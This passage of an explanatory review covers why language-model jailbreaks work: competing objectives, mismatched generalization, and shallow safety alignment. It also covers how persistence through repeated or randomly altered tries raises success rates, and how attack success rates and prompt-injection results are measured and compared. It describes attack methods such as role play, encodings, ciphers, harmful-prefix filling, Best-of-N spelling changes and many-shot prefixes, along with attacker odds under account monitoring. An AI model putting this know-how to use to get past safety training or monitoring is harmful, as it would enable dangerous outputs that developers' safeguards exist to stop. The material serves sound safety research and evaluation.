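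The researchers then tried the three best attacks on 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. The strongest theory-built combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. The best popular attack reached 86% on GPT-4, so the combination's lead there shrank from 19 percentage points to 7. The popular attack failed every time on Claude. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the model refused even a harmless question wrapped in one of the role-play attacks.

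This is the clearest case of researchers using a theory of jailbreaking to produce new attacks. The new attacks worked on a model that had resisted the popular ones, and on requests that nobody had used to tune them. A fairer comparison than the popular attacks would be attacks designed by people who had never heard of the two theories but had the same models and the same time. The headline result is that at least one of 28 attacks worked on each of the 32 requests, which gives the attacker 28 tries per request.

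The success rates are out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced these models many times. The companies also kept the details of their safety training private, so Wei and colleagues inferred what the training had missed from which attacks worked. They say they could offer only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

### The first few words of a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's reply. They called this shallow safety alignment.

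The researchers first tested models with no safety training. The pretrained version of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 requests. When the researchers started the model's reply with an apology and a refusal, the rate dropped to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma 7B, it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model without safety training can thus look nearly as safe as one with it if its reply starts with a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect just by teaching the model to start that way.

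Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its pretrained version by measuring how far apart their probabilities were at each token of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less over the later ones. When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful responses climbed quickly from near zero to over 50%.

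The reason is easiest to see by splitting up the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x. Write h₁ for its first token:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by making its first token very unlikely, without changing how likely the rest is once that token appears. Then anything that gets the model past the first token gets the rest of the answer as well. Ordinary safety training does little to correct this. People who write example responses don't write refusals that begin with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, and once those reliably open with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

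This turns the second step of competing objectives into a mechanism that developers can change. If refusal is weak because models never practise refusing late, then practice should help. Qi and colleagues tested this by training the chat version of Llama 2 on 256 examples in which the reply starts out harmful and then breaks off into a refusal. The loss they minimised was

α · E[−log P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log P(y | z)]

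where r is the refusal and h₁…hₖ is the harmful beginning. In half the cases k was zero, which makes an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was anywhere from 1 to 100 tokens. The second term, with harmless requests z and the model's own earlier responses y, kept it from forgetting how to be useful. They set α to 0.2. A general measure of helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The table gives attack success rates before and after, with GPT-4 as the judge for the main set of requests.

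| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised gibberish string, main request set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised gibberish string, a second set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, main request set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, a third set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

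The first two rows aren't very surprising, because the model was trained on almost exactly that situation. The other four are better evidence for the theory, because the training examples contained no gibberish strings or unusual sampling settings. According to the theory, both attacks work by changing the opening of the reply. Attackers search for gibberish strings that produce an agreeable first phrase, and random sampling sometimes misses the usual refusal by chance. Training aimed at the opening made both attacks less successful, but the gibberish attacks kept between 29% and 50% of their original success rate. Either the training didn't go deep enough or the strings do something besides starting the reply off badly.

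A second experiment also supports this idea. Further training on 100 harmful examples normally raises Llama 2's rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers changed the training method so that the model's probabilities for the first five tokens could move very little, the rate reached only 4.6%. This suggests that refusals depend more on the first few tokens than on the rest of the reply.

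Later work supports the general idea but complicates the emphasis on first words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe text much further into the reply. Its average effect between the 20th and 100th tokens was 2.7 times that of a standard method, and the resulting models better resisted attacks that supply the start of the reply. But *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that harmful text can redirect a reply even after the model has begun to refuse. The paper suggests that the underlying problem is models' tendency to stay consistent with whatever they have just written, and that safety training mainly affects the first words as a result. If so, training has to teach the model to recover at any point in the reply.

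### Do gaps matter more as models gain skills?

The theory of mismatched generalization predicts that as models learn to read more kinds of input from pretraining, the gap between what they can read and what their safety training covers will grow, unless safety training expands just as fast. For example, Wei and colleagues guessed that a future GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 could not do so reliably, and 62% of its responses to that attack were unclear.

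In the paper's results, GPT-4 resisted a familiar attack better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did but was more vulnerable to an unfamiliar one, as the theory predicts. The success rate of the best popular role-play attack fell from 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75% on GPT-4, while that of the encoding attack rose from 3% to 34%. With the encoding attack, 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses were unclear because the model could not read the encoding, whereas none of GPT-4's were. This evidence comes from one pair of models and 32 requests.

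A simple success rate can hide an intermediate stage, in which a model understands an unusual input well enough to comply but not well enough to give a good answer. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of attack on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that they had further trained to be more susceptible to them. Their judge, GPT-4o mini, recorded whether the model refused and rated how specific and convincing its answer was. For most attacks, lower refusal rates closely tracked higher answer scores. But many attacks that used ciphers or low-resource languages (languages with little text to train on) scored much lower than their refusal rates would suggest.

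Murphy and colleagues think the unusual formats made the answers worse, and note that such attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at those ciphers and languages. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since judges disagree over low-resource languages. This kind of judge also scores only how clear and direct an answer is, not whether it is correct.

### The jailbreak tax

Checking whether a harmful answer is right takes an expert, and it might be dangerous to try. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way around this. They made models refuse harmless questions that have known answers, in mathematics and biology, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

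jailbreak tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

A₀ is the model's accuracy before it was made to refuse, and A₁ is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak got an answer. A drop from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. Leaving out the refusals keeps the tax separate from the attack success rate.

The researchers produced the refusals in three ways: by instructing the model not to answer, by training it not to, and by rewording school mathematics problems to be about topics like bombs and drug trafficking. Because rewording alone might make a problem harder, they also wrote versions about odd but harmless topics such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

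The researchers tried eight attacks on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the loss of accuracy varied enormously. Filling the prompt with examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy only a little. The largest loss came from an attack that used a second language model to keep rewriting the request, using methods such as role play, fiction and emotional appeals. It reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, from about 94% to about 8%. Rewriting may also have garbled some of the questions, so the researchers tried to limit that risk with a version that changed only the text around the question. On Claude, two rewriting attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

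Across attacks, there was no clear relation between success rate and tax, the accuracy a model loses under an attack. A red-teamer who ranks attacks by how often the model stops refusing could easily put one that yields mostly wrong answers at the top. The tax was not limited to odd encodings, since attacks in fluent English were among those that reduced accuracy most. The 405-billion-parameter Llama lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

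Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about size in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology questions from five benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 used some kind of encoding. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They did the same for the plain questions.

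The table averages the accuracies they report over the five benchmarks. The last column is the average relative loss.

| Model | Accuracy, no jailbreak | Accuracy, jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

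Even the 7.7% is mostly due to one benchmark, on planning DNA cloning experiments, where Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its accuracy. On the other four it lost 3.5% on average. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the figures are already dated, but based on the trend, the new models should lose less accuracy.

Models improved most slowly on encodings. Losses from other attacks dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed in single digits, while losses from complex ciphers shrank gradually from model to model. In a check of three models' transcripts, accuracy correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the model had decoded the question correctly, and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Longer encodings caused larger losses, but after the researchers controlled for length, more unusual-looking ones did not.

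Performance fell more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact. In a preliminary test with agents on open-ended biology tasks, nine of the attacks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. That number is rough because the agents kept switching from the ciphers back to plain text.

The two studies' results on size may differ because they used different attacks. Zhu's attacks all use fixed templates, which leave the question intact or at least recoverable by a model that decodes well. In Nikolić's study, the attacks with the largest jailbreak tax had another model rewrite the request, and greater skill may not help much if the rewriting obscured or changed the question. The studies also used models from different companies. It seems safer to say that skill reduces the tax on encodings than that it reduces the tax on every jailbreak.

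For mismatched generalization, this confirms half of the prediction. Newer models read more encodings and think more clearly while using them, so an attacker who found a gap in safety training would now get a better answer than before. But Zhu and colleagues asked harmless questions, so they measured whether the models could answer, not whether they would refuse. Testing the other half of the prediction, that safety training lags behind, would require sending encoded harmful requests to several generations of models. Developers who have read *Jailbroken* can include encodings in safety training, and if they do so thoroughly, a more skilled model needn't be easier to attack.

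### Explaining any success afterwards

The main objection to both theories is that they fit almost any jailbreak once it has worked. Every successful jailbreak gets a model to comply with a harmful request, so one can always say that following instructions outweighed safety. The model also didn't refuse the prompt, so one can always say that safety training failed to cover it. One can explain failures just as easily by saying that safety outweighed following instructions, that the training did cover the input, or that the model wasn't skilled enough to understand it. The agreeable opening phrase succeeded on 22% of requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, and an attacker couldn't have used the theory of competing objectives to predict which model to try it on.

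Attempts to make the categories precise have mostly added more categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* defines competing objectives as the region where a response is both helpful and harmful, and mismatched generalization as the region that the safety examples don't reach. It adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, for regions with too few safety examples, and a fourth group for attacks that mix the others. Every attack fits somewhere in these four groups. The difference between mismatched generalization and lack of robustness also depends on training data that companies rarely publish, so outsiders usually can't check which group an attack belongs to.

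The categories seem to matter for defence. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted 20 jailbreak detectors, including their own, by the kinds of attack each handles. They credited 19 with handling competing-objectives attacks but only 11 with handling mismatched generalization. Still, a developer who knows that a detector is weak against unusual inputs doesn't know which one an attacker will try next.

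A better reply to the objection is that the theories imply which changes in training should help, and developers can test that. Competing objectives implies that making a model bigger won't be enough. In the objective used to train InstructGPT, for example, the developers maximised roughly

reward − β · (distance from the starting model) + γ · (log-probability of pretraining text)

The last two terms reward the model for continuing text as it did before while it learns to be safe, so the conflict is part of the objective whatever the model's size. Wei and colleagues suggested introducing human values during pretraining instead of afterwards. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) does this but still calls truly deep alignment an open challenge.

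The experiment by Qi and colleagues is the strongest support for this reply. They used their account to predict in advance what kind of training should help and which attacks it should weaken, and they were right about attacks that the training examples didn't include. But the account doesn't settle what developers should do. *ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts that safety depends on a few early positions, yet proposes the opposite remedy. It trains the model to begin with an explicit decision about whether to comply, and to stick to it, instead of spreading refusal through the response. The paper reports that this closed the sampling route that normally gets around shallow training.

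Mismatched generalization gives less definite guidance, because developers have to know which inputs are missing before they can cover them. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by concluding that safety mechanisms should be as capable as the model they protect. A filter can flag an encoded request only if it can read the encoding, and one built on an equally capable model should be able to read whatever the protected model can, including encodings that no one has thought to list. Zhu and colleagues found that most of their 28 jailbreaks failed to get past Anthropic's current classifiers, but that the strongest got past them with little loss of accuracy.

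## The view that persistence matters more than theory

All of these theories attribute a successful jailbreak to something in the prompt. A simpler explanation is that attackers try many times. A chat model's replies are partly random, so an attacker who gets a refusal may succeed by asking again. The red-teamers with an "alchemist mindset", who just tried things, may have understood their success better than those who offered explanations for it.

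### A small chance, repeated

Suppose a single try succeeds with probability p, and the result of one try has no effect on the others. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) considers a request that succeeds on only 1% of tries. If an attacker sends it 392 times, the chance that every try fails is 0.99^392, or about 2%, so the chance of at least one success is about 98%. The number 392 comes from a real attack, published in 2023, that collected that many responses to each request. An attacker would need only 69 tries for an even chance of success.

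The formula also implies that when p is small, doubling it has almost the same effect as doubling the number of tries. If a theory leads a red-teamer to a prompt that works 2% of the time instead of 1%, a red-teamer with no theory can do about as well by making twice as many tries. Software can send thousands of prompts cheaply, so a theory has to improve the odds a lot before it matters.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repeating a request is enough to jailbreak a model. They took 160 base requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times. They used a temperature of 2.0, which makes the output unusually random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the earlier comparison, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed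 below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, though Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses.

This result counts against the view that those 17 methods worked because of their ingenuity. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and many of the requests were mild. The earlier comparison reported that 31% of the requests succeeded on Llama 2 when sent once, with no attack. Repeated attempts are more likely to work on a model that is already close to answering.

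The high temperature also mattered. In a separate experiment with 100 requests, the researchers tried 49 settings for how the software picks each token and collected 49 responses per request at each setting. The average success rate per response stayed at about 20% across most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with the temperature.

To see how that can happen, suppose ten requests succeed 20% of the time on average. If two always succeed and the other eight never do, 49 tries at each will succeed on only two, the same as one try. If each request succeeds 20% of the time, 49 tries at each will almost certainly succeed on all ten. Raising the temperature spread the chances more evenly. It made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, but it lifted others from practically zero to slightly above it, which is often enough when the attacker has 49 tries.

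### Random changes to the prompt

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, took persistence much further. Their program makes random changes to the text of a request, such as shuffling letters and switching capitals, while keeping it readable. It sends the result to the model and repeats this with new changes until GPT-4o judges an attack successful or the program runs out of tries. The program uses no theory of the model, and failed attempts don't affect later ones.

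"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" allowed up to 10,000 tries on each of 159 requests from HarmBench. The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, which matters because a judge that wrongly counts one refusal in a thousand as a success will almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000 tries.

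The success rate grew quickly at first and then more and more slowly. It roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where N is the number of tries and the researchers chose a and b to fit the data. The value of b, which sets how fast the rate climbs, was similar for many of the models, while a varied a lot. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate was 41% after 100 tries. A curve through that figure and the final 78% has a b of about 0.28. It implies a rate of 62% after 1,000 tries and would take about 220,000 tries to reach 90%.

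That is far slower than the formula for independent tries predicts. If every request had the same fixed chance of success, a rate of 41% after 100 tries would have risen to more than 99% after 1,000. The slow climb suggests that the requests differ enormously in difficulty, and that the attack succeeds on the easy ones early and spends most of its tries on the hard ones.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to forecast results at 10,000. For text prompts, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and tended to be too low for the models with the highest final success rates. The same method, extrapolated to 7,200 tries, had average errors of 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for recorded speech. This is impressive, since few folk theories have produced any numerical forecast. But the forecasts are narrow, because the attack, the model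 and the requests all stay the same and only the number of tries changes. They also estimate how many requests will succeed without identifying which ones.

The researchers also looked for a pattern in the changes that worked. They showed models a list of altered prompts that had succeeded and a list that had failed, and asked for a description of each. The descriptions did not differ significantly. For speech, where each change is made to a measurable quantity such as speed or pitch, they found no significant relationship between the changes and the content of the request. They conclude that the attack works because it adds variety to the input, not because particular changes have particular effects.

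Asking a model to describe two lists is a fairly crude test that could have missed a subtle pattern. Other results in the paper suggest that the wording of a prompt did matter. When the researchers sent successful text prompts again, 100 times each, they got harmful responses about 30% of the time on average (46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro). A prompt that had succeeded only by luck would have failed nearly every time. The random search was apparently finding prompts much more likely to work than the typical one, though nobody could say what they had in common.

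Repeating the plain request was also much less effective than altering it. With 500 tries each, altered prompts succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests on three leading models, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for unaltered prompts. Plain repetition therefore succeeded on less than 20% of requests on all three, compared with the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got from Llama 2 in 50 tries. The requests, models and temperatures all differed, so it isn't clear which explains the gap, but the Llama 2 result doesn't hold everywhere.

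Mismatched generalization could explain why altered prompts do better, since safety training probably includes few requests with scrambled spelling. But if so, the most heavily scrambled versions should work best, and the comparison of successes and failures showed no such pattern.

All of these models now have successors. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, reports far less success with fixed disguises on newer ones. It made about 50,000 attempts per model with templates that encode a request, split it up or wrap it in role play, and confirmed success in at most 0.2% of them. Nearly all of its confirmed jailbreaks came from a method in which a second model reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt. These usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewrites added little. So what the attacker changes between tries seems to matter a great deal. However, part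 of the early success may only reflect easy requests, on which almost any method would succeed early.

### Success rates by number of attempts

Anthropic publishes attack success rates by number of attempts in the system cards where it reports safety tests of new models. Most of these figures are for prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts is the same.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that tests attacks on models using software tools. Thousands of expert red-teamers had attacked models in Gray Swan's online arena, and the firm selected attacks that had worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt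 had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

Differences between the test cases could account for the whole gap. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the cases and no chance in the others, the success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Three numbers aren't enough to prove this explanation. The attacks may also resemble one another, so that a model that resists one tends to resist the next. And in the cases where 100 attempts failed, 10,000 might succeed.

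The system card has separate results for coding and for computer use, in which the model operates a computer through its screen. The attacker in these tests was Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks as it goes. The table compares the published rates with the rates that independent attempts would give. The last two rows are from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injection, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The other rows are for models without additional safeguards. The sources don't specify whether the models in the Gray Swan benchmark had any.

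| Test and model | One attempt | More attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Coding, Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% after 200 | 45% |
| Coding, Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% after 200 | 75% |
| Coding, Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% after 200 | 100% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.5, standard | 0.71% | 28.6% after 200 | 76% |
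| Indirect injection, Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Indirect injection, Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

More attempts raised the success rate in every row, by a factor of between 4 and 40. But the rates are always lower than the formula gives, and the gap is large wherever the attacker had 100 attempts or more. This is more surprising for Shade than for a fixed list of attacks, because Shade learns from failure, which should push its success rate above the formula's. Some of the scenarios must have been very hard for Shade.

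The tests with Shade also look small. The computer-use rates after 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios and that 28.6% is four of them. The coding rates would fit 40 scenarios.

Persistence helped attackers in some settings but not in others. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, Opus 4.5 resisted every computer-use attack through 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that computer-use attacks on the next model, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. In coding, it reports, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Anthropic had said after Opus 4.5's perfect score that it would develop stronger attacks, so the two models may not have faced the same computer-use test.

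Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, had the lowest attack success rate of the models in the comparison that Schneier quotes. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and in 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. These figures are already slightly out of date, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced newer models in November.

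Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, sampled up to five responses per prompt from small open models. They found that a single response understates how vulnerable a model is, and that most of the increase in measured vulnerability came by about the third response. They recommend moderate sampling as a practical compromise. That may be reasonable for weakly trained models, but a request that succeeds on 1% of tries has only about a 5% chance of succeeding in five responses, so testing can still miss most of what a patient attacker would find even when the results level off after three.

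### Which requests and models will give way

The formula for repeated tries needs a value for p, the chance that a single try succeeds, but the persistence view doesn't explain what determines p. A red-teamer who believes only in persistence can expect to succeed eventually but can't predict on which request or against which model.

Some requests are harder than others on nearly every model, and a good theory should explain why. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of tries each took, and the rankings were similar across models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The main exception was a version of Llama 3 with a defence that works on the model's internal activity, where the correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5.

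Researchers don't need such a theory to predict which models are vulnerable to attacks. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) made such predictions by comparing how models answer. They collected responses from 79 models to 2,622 prompts, most of them attacks. Software converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers used the average distance between models' responses to place the models on a kind of map. To assess a new model, they sent it a few of the prompts, found its place on the map and estimated the attacks' success rate against it from the known rates for the other models.

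They compared this with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that gives each language model i a susceptibility θᵢ and each prompt j a difficulty dⱼ:

P(prompt j succeeds on model i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − dⱼ)))

With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model predicted success rates better than the map. A combination of the map, the Rasch model and a simple count of successes did best. With five prompts, the combination's average error was 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

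Helm and colleagues also tried to pick out the most susceptible quarter of the models, using the map and the simple count together. They scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50, on a scale where a perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.25. With 50 prompts, the method gave the count 84% of the weight, so the map contributed little. A red-teamer who wants to know how vulnerable a model is could therefore do nearly as well by sending it 50 varied attacks and counting how many work.

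The map was more useful for showing what correlates with susceptibility. Harmless prompts predicted attack success rates about as well as the typical category of harmful prompts did, which suggests that a model's general manner of answering is related to how easily attacks succeed against it. But that manner can change with the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model). When the researchers gave one small model, Gemma 3 4B, 100 different system prompts, the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%.

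The main limit of these forecasts is that they predict a model's average over a fixed set of attacks, so they can't help a red-teamer choose between a persona and an encoding. The judge used for the scores above also checked only for refusal phrases and very short replies, though a stricter judge ranked the models similarly. Newer models have since replaced some of those in the collection, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

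### Attacks that work the first time, and on other models

Persistence also doesn't explain why some attacks succeed in few attempts. The strongest combination prompt in *Jailbroken*, for example, worked on almost any request with GPT-4 without being repeated.

Transfer, the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was made for, is also hard for this view to explain. If a prompt worked only because its author got lucky on the fortieth try, it should do no better on a second model than any other prompt would. Yet Gray Swan assembled its benchmark from attacks that had worked on several models. A defender of the view could answer that a pool with thousands of contributors will contain some prompts that worked on several models by chance. Ruling this out would require testing the selected attacks on a new model alongside a random sample from the same pool.

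Hughes and colleagues found more direct evidence that a good attack can replace many tries. They combined their random changes with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of compliance. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this prefix alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Combined with the random changes, it reached a 74% success rate in 274 tries, where random changes alone had needed about 6,000. The persona theory and the narrative theory can both explain why such examples would help, so this result doesn't favour either. But adding the prefix saved more than 95% of the tries, and a random search of spelling changes would never have produced that prefix.

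### When tries are limited

A theory is also more valuable when failed attempts are expensive or risky. Attempts can cost very little. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 to run their attack with 100 tries on GPT-4o, which was enough for a 50% success rate. The risk of being caught may be more of a deterrent, because 10,000 misspelled versions of a harmful request are easy to notice in an account's history.

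Suppose that the provider closes the account after a failed attempt with probability c. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + c − pc)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and there is no monitoring, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. If each failure carries even a 1% risk of losing the account, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 50%, and with a 5% risk it falls to 17%. At the 5% risk, doubling p to 2% would raise that chance to 29%, while being willing to try more times would not raise it. A theory that improves the odds is therefore worth much more to an attacker who has few tries.

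There is little public evidence on how providers use such monitoring. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past its safeguards. This shows that the company can review past usage, but not how often it closes accounts or after how many attempts. Attackers can also open new accounts, and no provider monitors someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

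Developers can also reduce p. Anthropic reported that improved safeguards for its browser agent cut the share of prompt injections that succeeded against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4% in a test with a Best-of-N attacker. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about six times as many to have the same chance of success. An attacker who plants an injection in a web page doesn't need an Anthropic account, but each attempt happens only when someone's agent opens the page.

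## How attack success rates are counted and judged

Nearly all the evidence for these theories, and for the persistence view, consists of attack success rates. Testing a prediction that a persona will work better than an encoding, for example, means comparing the success rates of the two attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published rates can't support such comparisons because they measure different things or measure them badly.

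### What a success rate estimates

The argument starts from an analogy with drug trials. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. Doctors care about these figures because they suggest how future patients will do. If the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new drug and three years for the old one, nobody would accept the comparison, even with thousands more patients.

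An ASR is also an estimate of something that experimenters can't observe directly, which is how likely the attack is to succeed on harmful requests in general. To define that probability, they have to specify the attacker's goal and resources (including the number of tries), the kind of requests they care about, and what counts as success. In symbols,

α = Pr(s(r, x) = 1)

where x is a base request of the chosen kind, r is the response that the attacker gets, and s equals 1 if the response meets the definition of success. In the experiment itself, a short list of requests stands in for all requests of that kind, and the judge stands in for s.

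Comparing two attack success rates makes sense if both estimate the same kind of underlying quantity and both estimate it accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call these requirements conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Neither is enough alone. For example, researchers could define success as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but learn nothing about safety.

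### Different numbers of tries

Chouldechova and colleagues' clearest example of a failure of coherence is a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Huang's attack varies the settings that control how software picks each token and leaves the request unchanged. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the paper reported success rates of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for Zou's search for gibberish strings.

For the new attack, the researchers collected 392 responses per request, eight at each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. For the gibberish attack, they ran the search for 500 steps, sent the final string once and judged the single response. The new attack's 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while the gibberish attack's 0.31 is the share for which its only response succeeded.

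Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, in which the gibberish attack also gets 392 tries, using strings the search produced along the way. The new attack might still do better, but the published figures don't show whether it would.

Attacks can be compared more fairly by giving each the same number of tries, as *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did for 11 attacks. It counted every call to the target model, including those an attack made while warming up or exploring. One attack used a second model to build a tree of possible prompts and discard the weak branches. Another used the random spelling changes that Hughes and colleagues had tested. On Llama 3.1 8B, the tree search had a higher success rate after five calls (60.5% to 43.5%), but the random changes were ahead after 100 calls (96.0% to 91.5%).

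Both orderings are correct for their number of calls, so a method that uses no theory of the model can look worse or better than a sophisticated one depending on when the experimenters stop. The order also depends on the target. On GPT-4o, the tree search still led after 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%. Counting only calls to the target leaves out the many calls the tree search makes to its second model, which the random changes don't need. He and colleagues point out that using the same requests and judges doesn't make the comparison equal, because many evaluations let each attack keep its original search settings.

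### The best setting and the average setting

Most attacks also have their own settings, and papers often report only the best result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) studied an attack in which a second model revises the prompt after each response. The attack's developers had written three sets of instructions for that second model. After three rounds on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, the attack's success rate was 53% with the instructions to use role play, 55% with those to use logical argument and 69% with those to appeal to authority.

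A paper might report only the 69%. But the average over all three sets of instructions and one to three rounds was 39.7%, and at least one of the three sets worked on 88% of the requests. Maple and colleagues propose reporting all of these figures, along with a measure of how unusual the best setting is:

(best − average) / best = (69 − 39.7) / 69 ≈ 0.42

The gap can be much larger. They tried 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a cipher within the prompt, again on the same model. The best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average success rate was 16%. For every request, at least one setting succeeded.

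They discuss the objection that the best result is the right one to report because it represents what an attacker can do. They agree that it is meaningful, but reply that it hides how much the attacker had to search to find the setting that produced it. A red-teamer who has to commit to a setting before seeing any results should therefore predict a result closer to the average than to the best.

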